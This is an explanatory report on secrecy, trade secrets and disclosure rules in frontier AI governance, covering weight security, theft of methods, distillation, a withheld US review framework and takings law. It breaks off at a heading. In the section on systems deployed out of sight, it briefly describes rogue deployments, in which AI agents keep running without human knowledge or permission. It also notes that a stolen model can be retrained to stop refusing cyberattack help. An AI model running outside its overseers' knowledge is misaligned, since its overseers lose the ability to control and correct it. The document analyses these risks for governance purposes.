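# Secrecy, trade secrets and transparency standards in the governance of advanced AI

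## What AI developers keep secret, and what it means to deploy a system unseen

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems built on them. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, develop most of it. They give the public access to many of their models but keep much of the work behind them private, including how they trained a model, what data they used, how it performed in tests for dangerous abilities, and sometimes its existence. Governments and outside researchers assessing a model's safety have to get most of their facts from the company that made it. How much companies should have to disclose, and to whom, is one of the main disputes in AI governance.

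Major AI developers leave large gaps in what they disclose. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by the state's governor, cites a 2024 scorecard on which major developers averaged 34% for transparency about training data, 31% for what they do to reduce risks and 15% for the effects of their models once people use them. The scores are two years old and rest on reports the developers submitted, so they are a rough guide at best.

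### What there is to hide

Developers usually guard model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, most closely. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's permission or oversight. Some companies publish their weights anyway, as Meta did with Llama 3.3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek did with R1. Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for training or running models better or more cheaply. Stealing weights requires copying very large files, whereas an engineer who changes jobs can simply remember a method.

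Publishing the weights does not settle the rest. Bommasani and colleagues warn against treating openness and transparency as the same thing, since a company can let anyone download a model and still say nothing about its data or its testing. (In the 2024 scores, developers of downloadable models did disclose more on average, especially about how they had built them.)

Other items seem harmless to disclose, but the risk depends on who reads them. One example is how a developer uses its compute, or processing power. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies report what share of their inference (running finished models, as opposed to training them) goes to models used inside the company. A rising share would suggest to both regulators and rivals that AI is taking over more of the company's own research,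 and rivals might speed up in response.

| Item | Who gains by seeing it | What harm its release could do | Why an overseer might need it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Rivals, criminals, hostile states; also independent researchers | Anyone can run or alter the model, and nobody can recall the copies | To test the model directly, and to check how well the developer guards it |
| Algorithmic secrets | Rival developers | Competitors catch up at little cost; dangerous abilities become cheaper to reach | To judge how fast abilities may grow, and what the training rewards |
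| Training data | Rivals, copyright holders, customers | Shows which sources are worth having; may expose personal information | To look for copyright breaches, illegal material and deliberate poisoning, concerns that Bommasani and colleagues raise |
| Compute used | Rivals, investors, forecasters | Gives away strategy, such as a large training run long before release | To see how quickly a developer is scaling up or automating its research |
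| Test results | Customers, researchers, attackers | Details of a failed safeguard help people get past it | To learn whether safeguards hold, and how hard anyone tried to break them |
| Capability levels | Rivals, governments | Tells competitors that a goal is within reach | To decide when stricter precautions are due |
| Incidents | Other developers, users, the press | Embarrassment and lawsuits; may expose a flaw before anyone repairs it | To know how often things go wrong in practice, and how badly |
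| Existence or internal use of a model | Rivals, policymakers, the public | Reveals product plans and working methods | To examine a model that may already be doing sensitive work before its release |

Some of these harms affect the public, while others affect only the company. Leaked weights can hurt both, because a criminal can misuse them and a rival can sell them. An embarrassing incident report mostly hurts the company that files it, which gives the company a reason to describe the report as a public danger. The legal scholars Cofone and Strandburg (2026) build their analysis on this conflict of interest in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*. They treat whoever runs a consequential algorithm as an agent of the public with private interests, and conclude that nobody should take the operator's claims about the need for secrecy at face value. Their examples come mostly from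 hiring, credit and policing, but developers of frontier models face much the same conflict.

How sensitive an item is also depends on how much detail is disclosed. Charnock and colleagues note that a developer can generally explain how it trains a model to behave well without exposing any particular weakness. But a precise description of the monitors meant to catch a misbehaving model could expose one.

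### Transparent to whom

A developer can be open with one party and closed to another, so calling it "transparent" means little without naming the audience. Cofone and Strandburg break disclosure into separate choices about what to reveal, when, to whom and on what legal basis. For frontier AI, the most important audiences are the public, regulators, auditors and rivals.

Publication reaches every audience at once. Bommasani and colleagues often favour it, because citizens, journalists and academics tend to notice technological harms first and governments have few staff to spare. But it also gives rivals and attackers the same information. Some material, such as partly redacted code, is also of little use to most readers.

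A regulator can receive more information through confidential reporting, which is disclosure to a public authority that does not publish the material. The information stays secret from the public, and the authority has to be fit to hold it. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) call for the authority to have secure computers, the technical skill to understand the reports, legal power to act on them, and independence.

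In a third-party audit, an outside body uses non-public information to check a developer's claims or practices, then reports its judgement. An embedded evaluator goes further and works inside the company, with access to some of its internal systems and staff. Charnock and colleagues describe a case in which a researcher from METR, a non-profit that assesses AI models, spent three weeks testing part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision). But an auditor brings its own conflict of interest. Cofone and Strandburg point out that intermediaries have interests too, and that it matters who funds them.

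Developers worry most about disclosing information to rivals, but rivals can also use warnings about risks. If one company finds that its model helps with a cyberattack, other companies' models probably do too. Kolt and colleagues therefore propose that developers report details of training runs and planned applications only to government, but share risk assessments, incidents (including near misses) and safety measures with other developers and independent experts as well as government. A developer would receive such reports only if it contributed its own. They admit that these categories overlap. A technique for making a model follow instructions reliably is a safety measure but also improves the product, and they leave open how to classify it.

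### Trade secrets, patents and classified information

Much of what a developer hides is legally a trade secret. The main American federal definition, in the U.S. Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), has two tests. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and the information must have actual or potential economic value because other people who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. The second test referred to what "the public" knew until 2016, when Congress replaced those words with a reference to people who could profit from the information.

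Almost any information can qualify as a trade secret. *18 U.S.C. § 1831 Element Three*, an archived part of the U.S. Department of Justice's manual for prosecutors, described the definition as "very broad". *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) lists what might qualify at an AI company, including weights, algorithms, system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), research ideas, business strategy and knowledge of what does not work. It also lists the mere fact that a company has reached a capability. Suppose a laboratory finds that its model can do a valuable task that no other model can, and tells only a dozen employees, all bound to secrecy. A competitor that learned this would know the goal was achievable and worth spending money on. The fact has value because it is secret, and the laboratory has guarded it, so it can meet both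 tests for a trade secret.

Firms do not have to register a trade secret or have it approved. In *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, Hattingh (2026) observes that a firm often learns whether its information qualifies only when somebody disputes the claim in court, and until then it has every incentive to assume that it does. Companies have claimed trade secrecy over fracking chemicals, cigarette ingredients and the diversity of their workforces. Hattingh reports that xAI is making a similar claim in court against a California law that requires developers to publish high-level information about their training data.

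Trade secret protection is narrower than the definition suggests. It covers theft, bribery, espionage and broken promises of confidentiality, but the U.S. Code expressly allows rivals to reverse engineer a product or make the same discovery independently. Cofone and Strandburg add that a government that orders disclosure does not commit misappropriation, the wrong that trade secret law punishes, although American companies may have a separate constitutional claim.

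A patent, by contrast, requires the inventor to publish enough detail for others to reproduce the invention, and in return lets the inventor exclude them from using it for a limited time. According to *Trade Secret Policy*, a page from the US patent office, a patent can hold even against someone who makes the discovery independently, but it expires, whereas a trade secret lasts until somebody discovers or leaks it. *Trade Secrets*, from the UN's intellectual property agency, WIPO, explains that someone who independently invents a secret process can patent it. Even so, a post on the law blog Written Description (2025) finds that the usual considerations favour secrecy for algorithms, training data, model architecture and weights, chiefly because they are easy to keep secret.

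Classification of state secrets starts with an official's decision. Under the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), an authorised official may classify information only if it falls into a listed category, such as weapons systems or scientific matters bearing on national security, and the official can describe the damage that a leak could reasonably cause. The government must also own or control the information, or have produced or commissioned it. A private company's model weights do not meet that condition merely because they are dangerous. Officials must set a date or event for declassification, normally within ten years and for most material within 25. They may not classify anything to prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. A company, by contrast, can keep a trade secret solely for commercial advantage, and for as long as it can prevent disclosure.

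### Rules for disclosure, auditing and interoperability

"Transparency standards" can refer to quite different instruments. A disclosure rule specifies what a developer must report, to whom and how often. Such rules can come from legislation, or a company can commit itself through a safety framework, its written policy for assessing and managing catastrophic risks from its models. These voluntary commitments are often limited. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which compares twelve companies' policies, three companies commit to publishing risk assessments on an ongoing basis, and most only list the kinds of risk they cover. Microsoft promises to publish relevant evaluations while taking care over information hazards, facts that could help someone do harm.

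Audit standards set how much an assessor may see and for how long, who pays, and what the assessor may say afterwards. Bommasani and colleagues want these terms disclosed for any outside test, because readers may otherwise mistake a brief look for an assurance of safety. A disclosure rule is weak without some outside check. Charnock and colleagues concede that, under their own proposal, a developer could understate the risks of its internal models if nobody else can examine them. They think the incentive to mislead is weak because regulators could later hold a published statement against the company, but that would deter a company only if it expected someone to find out.

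An interoperability standard is a published specification that lets systems from different makers exchange data or instructions. Email standards, for example, let a message sent from one company's program arrive in another's. A developer can fully follow such a standard without revealing anything about how it trained its model. These standards still affect secrecy because a common format can also carry identification, such as a marker that identifies a website's visitor as an AI agent and names its operator.

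### Systems deployed out of sight

Covert deployment is any use of an AI system that is hidden from those entitled to know about it. Who is entitled to know is disputed. A company wrongs nobody by testing a new model without telling its competitors, but people disagree about how far that changes when the model is powerful and the company hasn't told a regulator or the public.

Undisclosed internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company without telling outsiders. A laboratory might finish a model in January, use it to write code for its successor, and not tell the public, rivals or perhaps even regulators about it until June. Charnock and colleagues cite one case that became public, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described as "widely used internally during the later stages of its development". Earlier writers counted a deployment as internal only if the developer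 kept the model to itself. Charnock and colleagues include any model that does privileged work inside the company, such as generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can use it too. Under the older definition, a developer could remove its most sensitive internal uses from the count by releasing the model.

In a rogue deployment, even the company doesn't know the system is running. The term refers to AI agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission, such as a group that keeps working on a company's servers after staff believe the job has ended. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside leading AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation.

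A clandestine project is AI development or use that a company or state conceals from regulators or treaty partners. For example, a government might sign an agreement to limit large training runs and then carry one out in an undeclared data centre. Reporting duties are hard to apply to such a project because they rely on someone who knows the facts and is willing to disclose them, and the people in charge know the facts but are hiding them. They are also hard to apply to a rogue deployment, but there the reason is that nobody at the company knows about it.

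There are three competing approaches to this hidden material. The first is to secure weights and methods so that criminals and hostile states cannot steal them. The second is to treat the same know-how as commercial property, which a company may keep secret because it paid for the work and would have less reason to do it if rivals could read the results. The third is to require audits, disclosure and common technical standards, because outsiders otherwise have to trust the developer about what its systems can do and where they are running.

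## The case for secrecy as protection against theft and misuse

The security case for keeping a model's weights secret starts with the fact that anyone who copies them gets the model without having to train it. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, says that training a leading model takes a world-class team, months of research and tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Helen Toner, who is interim head of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, estimates that the weights of a leading model fill several terabytes, which makes them hard but not impossible to steal. A thief could also retrain the model, for example so that it no longer refuses to help with a cyberattack.

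A stolen model gives the thief only that model, whereas a stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Anyone who had stolen this technique before its inventors published it could have made each of their later models much more useful. The report also cites an estimate that better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

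A thief still needs chips, data and engineers to use most methods, so a stolen secret is far more useful to a large laboratory than to a criminal gang. But some methods need few of these resources. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that techniques for improving a trained model could let a small team, or even one person, get better results from a model that anyone can download.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a well-known version of the argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought that American laboratories guarded their methods so poorly that they would leak the main breakthroughs behind human-level AI to the Chinese government within one or two years. He also argued that a lead of a year or two over China would leave time to make very advanced systems safe, while a lead of a month or two would force everyone to rush. His deadline has passed. None of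 the thefts that Toner described to senators in April 2026 fits his prediction, but it may have come true without the public knowing.

### A lead as time for safety work

The argument that secrecy gives developers time to work on safety predates the current AI race. Bostrom (2017) developed it in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, when Google, Facebook and other leading developers still regularly published their research. If all laboratories can read the same algorithms and code, they differ mainly in compute and data, so more of them end up close to the front. Suppose the leader then finishes a very capable system and needs another six months to design and test a way of controlling it. If its rivals are only a few weeks behind, stopping for six months means giving up the lead, perhaps to a less careful team.

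A developer that is far ahead can also accept, for a while, a safety measure that makes its system slower or less capable, but in a close race it may lose by doing so. Bostrom adds that with more teams near the front, it is more likely that at least one will go ahead without safeguards.

This argument shows that a developer with a lead could pause, but not that it would. A company with a secret lead could use it to make a profit or get further ahead, and outsiders who don't know about the lead can't press the company to slow down. (Researchers have used formal models of races to study a separate question, whether rivals take fewer risks when they can see each other's progress.) Bostrom also acknowledges that secrecy makes it more likely that a small group will control the benefits of advanced AI, a danger that OpenAI's founders gave as one of their reasons for starting an open laboratory.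 He still judges that, on balance, a closer race makes an existential catastrophe more likely.

He does not conclude that developers should keep everything secret, because he treats openness as several separate choices:

- **Safety techniques and risk analysis.** Sharing these is good as long as it gives away little else. Bostrom suggests that outsiders may add more to safety work than to other research, since a developer can more easily fool itself about whether a system is safe than about whether it works.
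- **Goals and governance.** Openness here is generally welcome. Rivals who expect to share in the benefits of someone else's success have less reason to cut corners.
- **Capabilities.** The effect is mixed. Society gets more time to prepare and governments can see when to step in, but the news may also intensify the race.
- **Science and source code.** These are his main worry, and the date matters. Methods published long before the critical stage will probably have spread by then anyway, so early publication costs little.

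A developer might therefore be open at first and become secretive later. But if rivals know it can become secretive at any time, its early openness does not assure them that it will share the final result.

Toner makes a similar distinction. She lists what governments and the public most need to know: the results of tests for dangerous abilities, the goals a model is trained to pursue, the developer's reasons for thinking its precautions are adequate, how far AI is automating the company's own research, and what whistleblowers report. She would mainly protect weights, architectures, training recipes and full datasets, which overlap little with that list. Figures on automated research are harder to classify because they would also interest rivals. In earlier testimony, which CSET published in 2025, she described protecting trade secrets and monitoring frontier developers as national security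 interests that the government can pursue at the same time.

John Villasenor, a professor of law and engineering, was more cautious at the same hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives. He said many transparency duties would involve trade secrets, and that whether a rule can avoid them probably depends on the industry.

Toner also points out that companies already store their sensitive information on their own systems, where spies may reach it. Sending a copy to a secure government computer adds some risk, which should be compared with the risk the company already runs. A developer that withholds information from a regulator on security grounds should be able to show that its own security is better than the regulator's.

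### RAND's five security levels

Keeping a model's weights unpublished is only the first step in protecting them. The RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) identifies 38 ways an attacker might obtain weights and defines five security levels, each matched to a class of attacker.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
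| 1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers making an opportunistic attempt | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; an insider has less money but starts with access |
| 4 | Leading state-backed groups on a standard operation | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources |
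| 5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with access built up over decades |

The top level is meant to protect against attackers with a thousand times the budget of those considered at the third. Even at the top level, Nevo and colleagues claim only that the system could plausibly stop most such operations.

Outsiders can't easily tell which level a laboratory has reached. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, says that this information is not public and that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own hardware, including laptops. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most frontier developers may already follow the practices that the two lowest levels require for protecting methods. Level 5 is still being drafted, and the first revision of a detailed standard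 for it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared in May 2026. On this evidence, a state determined to get a company's weights would have a fair chance of succeeding.

Methods are harder to protect than weights because a company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, while its methods are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's memories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add six routes of theft to the original 38, including former employees, someone reading a screen over a researcher's shoulder, and a stranger drawing out information in conversation. Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means giving each employee only the information their job requires.

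The 20 experts in their study considered spying through people the most pressing threat. They also thought even amateurs could use some routes, such as exposed passwords and careless configuration, because success depends more on the victim's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. These are the judgements of a small group, and nobody has counted how often each kind of theft happens.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect strong protection, at levels 4 and 5, to require isolated buildings, vetting to government standards, and limits on travel, remote work and communication. Researchers who can't talk freely will usually make slower progress, which reduces the lead that secrecy is supposed to protect. Some of these measures may also be impossible without government help. Toner wants the law to let companies vet and monitor people with access to highly sensitive secrets, but she warns against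 broad measures targeting immigrants, because American laboratories depend heavily on foreign staff.

### How long AI secrets last

Protecting secrets is worthwhile only if they last long enough to matter. One indirect measure is how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag behind closed models, whose weights the developer keeps. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, put the lag at about four months in May 2026. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests models, put it at four to seven months on cyber tasks in July 2026. So when a closed model first becomes able to carry out a kind of attack, defenders may have around half a year before criminals can do the same with a model that no company monitors.

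Those figures suggest that locking up the weights delays misuse rather than preventing it, and the delay is useful only if somebody acts during it. Four months is long enough to repair many software flaws, if the companies responsible learn about them, but too short for the six months of safety work in Bostrom's example. The leader's nearest rival may also be another closed laboratory less than four months behind.

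A short lag does not by itself show that secrets leaked. Developers of open-weight models do original research and read what their competitors publish. Once one company sells a model that reasons at length before it answers, others know that the approach works and can develop it independently. Toner warns against making policy on the assumption that Chinese advances rest solely on theft.

Competitors can also make up for weaker methods with more compute. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, which is a rough average, a developer four months behind on methods could match the leader by using about 1.4 times as much. This suggests that a rich competitor could overcome a four-month lead in methods alone by buying more compute.

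Measuring the lead from a closed model's release leaves out any months when the developer was already using the model internally, so the real lead may be longer. A developer can also tune a model to well-known tests, which makes it appear closer to the front than it is in ordinary use.

A long lag would also not prove that secrets had held, because a laboratory short of chips could fall behind even with all of its rival's methods. Toner told the House of Representatives in 2025 that the biggest American advantage was access to advanced chips, and that the head of DeepSeek had named compute as his main limitation.

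#### Copying through the product

A rival can reproduce some of a model's abilities by sending it a large number of requests and training its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Developers routinely do this with their own models, and Google makes its smaller Gemini Flash models this way. But Anthropic has reported that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, used more than 24,000 accounts and 16 million interactions to distil its models in breach of its terms.

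That is roughly 700 interactions per account, which a busy legitimate customer could also produce. Toner expects that many measures against distillation would also block ordinary customers.

Distillation doesn't give the copier the weights, and it replaces only part of the work of building a model. Toner says that public information doesn't show how much distillation has helped Chinese developers, though she doubts that it is the main reason they keep up. It is still a problem for secrecy because the information gets out through the product that the company sells, which better server security doesn't prevent. A developer can limit who uses the model, but then it loses revenue.

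#### Staff moves, accidents and theft

Toner notes that an algorithmic secret may be a single sentence, and that researchers often take such secrets to a new employer or country. At the House hearing, Representative Massie asked whether the biggest risk was that somebody would simply hire the employees. Villasenor answered that he hoped employees would respect their duty of confidentiality, but conceded that there had been problems. Laboratories can sue over such moves, but the researcher will still know the secret.

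Some leaks are accidental, as when a researcher says too much at a conference or a party, or someone leaves an extra copy of a sensitive file on a less secure system. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a newer risk, in which an AI coding assistant with access to a company's whole codebase shows employees material from projects they don't have permission to see.

In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal communications and stole information about how the company develops its technology. Toner reports that in April 2026 hackers stole four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American laboratories.

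The best-known prosecution is that of Linwei Ding, a Chinese national who copied large amounts of confidential material while he worked at Google in 2022 and 2023. Much of it was about TPUs, the chips Google designs for AI. In January 2026 he became the first person convicted on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act, a federal law that makes stealing trade secrets a crime. The conviction may deter other employees, but it came at least two years after the copying and could not recover the information.

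These are only the known thefts. Toner doesn't describe any theft of a frontier model's weights, which fits the view that weights are easier to guard than methods, but a well-run theft might never be detected.

#### Which secrets leak fastest

Simple ideas probably leak fastest, especially when someone can explain them in a sentence or guess them from a product. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that some innovations give an advantage for only weeks, because better ones replace them or someone else discovers them too, while others may stay valuable for years. They found no strong link between a method's value and how easy it is to defend. For instance, the attention mechanism behind nearly all current language models is simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

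Complicated engineering is harder to steal. A full training system may have tens of thousands of lines of code, and an employee who leaves can remember the design but not all the details. Datasets are large, but hackers can copy them in bulk, as the Mercor breach showed, and distillation can recreate parts of them. A stolen chip design has limited use without a factory that can produce it, and the Taiwanese company TSMC runs most of the factories that can make the most advanced chips.

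Weights probably stay secret longest, but keeping them secret matters less as other models catch up. Once a free model has the same abilities, a criminal has little reason to steal the old one. Protection therefore matters most in the first months after a developer finishes a model.

### The unpublished American review framework

The United States government has tried to make use of those months. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

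Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The government and the developer choose those partners together so that organisations such as critical infrastructure operators can strengthen their defences early. The order says that it does not authorise any compulsory licence. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a May draft had allowed up to 90 days of government access and that some industry officials had pushed for 14.

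The agencies met their 1 August deadline for the voluntary framework. But the White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would use it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). Officials then told a few invited technology firms that they would not release it publicly, according to the news site Semafor. It was still unpublished when CBS News reported on it in September.

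#### Reasons for withholding it

The White House did not answer Semafor's request for its reasons, so outsiders have to infer them. If the test were published, developers could train for it, and hostile states could learn which abilities American officials can detect. If the exact threshold were known, developers could stay just below it. Examiners commonly keep their questions secret for good reason, although critics of "security by obscurity" distrust any safeguard that fails once people know how it works.

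The information officials collect also needs protection. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, warns that gathering sensitive model details and cyber-threat data in federal systems could attract attackers.

Even De Mooy (2026), a leading critic, agrees in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable in principle and that some technical detail should stay classified. But the security reasons apply mainly to the tests and their results. An attacker would probably gain little from knowing how long a review may last or how a company can appeal. The order calls for classifying the benchmarking process but not the voluntary framework.

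De Mooy offers export controls as a model. For decades the government has published the technical limits above which encryption or computer hardware falls under the rules, while keeping its methods of assessment classified. Companies could tell whether the rules applied to them without learning how officials judged the product. AI has no equally convenient measure. A limit based on training compute is easy to state, but a developer can make a finished model more capable with further training that barely adds to the total. De Mooy would therefore use a published limit only to decide which models need a closer look, and would use further tests to judge whether they are dangerous.

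#### Unchecked discretion and briefed incumbents

De Mooy objects mainly that outsiders cannot check how officials use their power. She points to the summer of 2026, when an export-control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 through a restricted two-week rollout. About 100 organisations have early access to models, but the government has not published how it selects them.

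She proposes a maximum review period, after which the developer may release the model unless officials cite a legal power to block the release. She also wants written reasons, a right of appeal, and yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed and the results. Officials could publish nearly all of this without revealing any tests.

The later White House accord, in which leading companies promised internal controls and outside auditors, did not fill the gap. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, broadly welcomes the accord but complains that it leaves unclear when and on what grounds the government may intervene.

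Other critics think the secrecy favours large companies. Stan (2026), in *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret*, reports that more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish the framework. Officials had previewed it with selected technology companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. Companies that have seen the terms can plan releases around them, while smaller competitors have to guess. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime". The order rules out a compulsory licence, but a voluntary review could work like one if large customers refused to buy models that had not passed it.

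The secrecy may also make the review less useful for security. Semafor reported that people in the industry feared companies without a briefing would not volunteer, because they don't know enough about what they would be agreeing to. The Congressional Research Service had already warned that a voluntary scheme could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part. Gaps would matter most for open-weight models, because the government can ask a company to withdraw a closed model or restrict access to it after release, but nobody can recall published weights.

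## The case for treating AI know-how as property

Developers also defend secrecy on commercial grounds, saying it protects their spending on new methods and data. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes this argument clearly in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), filed in its case against California's law on training data.

xAI says that a model is only as good as its training data, so developers look for good sources that their competitors are not using. In one of its examples, a developer collects legal briefs on common questions and uses them to train a better legal model. If that developer had to publish its sources, its rivals would know what to collect. They would still have to find or license the briefs themselves, so publication does not hand over the dataset, but it saves them the work of discovering which data help.

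Publication can also do more lasting damage than theft. A company can sue a thief and ask a court to stop him from using the secret. But once the information is public, it is no longer legally a trade secret, and every competitor may use it.

The argument assumes that companies would invest much less without secrecy, which is hard to test. Google and Facebook invested in AI for years while publishing much of their research, although they spent far less than developers do now and kept most of their data private. A developer with more chips or customers than its rivals can also make money even if those rivals know roughly what it did.

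Someone who accepts the commercial case can still support government oversight. Under confidential reporting, a regulator could read a full list of a developer's data sources and keep it from competitors. Hattingh thinks this could plausibly serve some of the public interest behind California's law. But customers choosing between models would not see the report. Hattingh also points out that people discover some risks only after information is published, as when someone learns that an ingredient listed on a product's label is toxic.

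### When forced disclosure takes property

American companies have a constitutional version of the commercial argument. The Fifth Amendment says that the government may not take private property for public use without just compensation. To use it against a disclosure law, a company has to establish three things:

1. **The information is property.** It qualifies if it is a trade secret under state or federal law.
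2. **The government has taken it.** Courts call an outright seizure a "per se" taking. If the government only regulates the property, they usually weigh the economic harm, the character and purpose of the government's action, and whether the owner had a "reasonable investment-backed expectation" that the law would protect the property.
3. **The company is entitled to a remedy.** The Constitution mentions only compensation, but companies usually want the court to stop the disclosure.

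The company's investment-backed expectation is often decisive. It depends on what the company had good reason to believe when it invested or handed over the information. A company that knew it would have to publish something can't easily complain when the government publishes it.

#### Monsanto's pesticide data

The main precedent is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto could not sell its pesticides until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) registered them, and it had spent more than $23.6 million on the health, safety and environmental data it submitted. Monsanto sued after Congress allowed the EPA in 1978 to publish most such data and to use one company's data when assessing another company's application.

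The Court held that trade secrets are property under the Fifth Amendment, even though they are intangible. It then ruled differently on data that Monsanto had submitted at different times.

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law said at the time | Would disclosure or use for rivals be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing about how the EPA could use or disclose these data | No |
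| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | Monsanto could mark data as trade secrets, and the EPA had to keep them confidential and could not use them for rivals without consent | Possibly, if Monsanto did not receive enough compensation |
| After 30 September 1978 | The EPA could disclose and use the data within limits set out in the new law | No |

Only the data from the middle period came with an explicit promise of secrecy, and Monsanto had relied on that promise. Before 1972, a criminal law punished officials who disclosed trade secrets without authority. The Court said that this law did not guarantee secrecy, because it left Congress free to authorise disclosure later.

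After 1978, Monsanto knew the terms when it submitted its data in return for the right to sell its products. The Court did not consider this exchange a taking, as long as the conditions were rationally related to a legitimate government interest.

Monsanto also argued that the law took its property to benefit competitors rather than the public. The Court disagreed, because Congress could reasonably decide that sparing companies from repeating expensive research would help the public. It also overturned an order that had stopped the EPA from applying the law, because Monsanto could sue the federal government for compensation instead.

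The 1978 law also protected investment in another way. A company that submitted data on a new active ingredient had exclusive use of them for ten years. For 15 years after a company submitted most other kinds of data, later applicants had to offer to pay it to use them. A competitor might therefore be able to read a published study but not use it freely to register its own product. Such a rule would be hard to apply to AI, because a developer doesn't need a government's permission to act on what it learns about a rival's dataset, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether it had done so.

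#### Tobacco ingredients in Massachusetts

Companies opposed to disclosure have a more favourable precedent in *Philip Morris Incorporated v. F Reilly* (2002), decided by the First Circuit, a federal appeals court. A 1996 Massachusetts law required tobacco companies to list the ingredients of every brand in descending order of quantity. The state could publish a list if it had a reasonable scientific basis for thinking that this "could reduce risks to public health", and if its attorney general advised that publication would not be an unconstitutional taking.

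The companies had spent millions of dollars on their recipes. Several had analysed competitors' products chemically, but could not turn the results into a working recipe. They said that a ranked list of ingredients would make this much easier, and Massachusetts did not dispute it.

The court blocked the law. It found that the law was poorly designed for its health purpose and that the speculative gains did not justify destroying the secrets, according to the summary in Tobacco Control Laws' *Philip Morris, Inc. v. Reilly c/w United States Tobacco Co. v. Reilly* (2002). Massachusetts had also offered the companies no substantial benefit in exchange, and it could not make them give up their constitutional rights merely to sell a legal product there.

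The decision is a weaker precedent than *Monsanto*. The law firm Holland & Knight (2004) notes that the three judges split three ways, so Judge Torruella's main opinion represents only his own view on some points. Courts in California also do not have to follow the First Circuit.

The same case contains some of the best evidence for confidential reporting. Texas also required tobacco companies to report each brand's ingredients in descending order, but prohibited officials from publishing any list that was a trade secret. The companies complied and never challenged the Texas law. They fought Massachusetts for six years over much the same information, mainly because the state might publish the lists.

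### California's AB 2013

California's Assembly Bill 2013, or AB 2013, requires developers to publish their information. The governor signed it in September 2024 and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Anyone who makes a generative AI system available to Californians must post a "high-level summary" of the datasets used to develop it. The summary has to cover at least twelve topics:

1. where the datasets came from, or who owns them
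2. how they serve the system's intended purpose
3. how many data points they contain, which the developer may give as a range
4. what types of data points they contain
5. whether any data are under copyright, trademark or patent, or whether everything is in the public domain
6. whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
7. whether they include personal information
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information
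9. whether the developer cleaned, processed or otherwise changed the data, and why
10. when the developer collected the data, and whether it is still collecting them
11. when it first used the datasets in development
12. whether it used synthetic data, which a computer generates

AB 2013 covers systems released since January 2022. It exempts some systems for security, aircraft and national defence, but it has no exemption for trade secrets, unlike newer laws on catastrophic risks from AI. Developers do not have to publish their model's weights, its architecture or the datasets themselves. The law sets no penalty of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through California's general unfair competition law.

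xAI sued on 29 December 2025. The next day it posted a short summary that, by its own account, revealed no trade secrets. It told the court that it feared California would want more. Much of the dispute is therefore about how detailed a "high-level summary" has to be.

#### xAI's property claim

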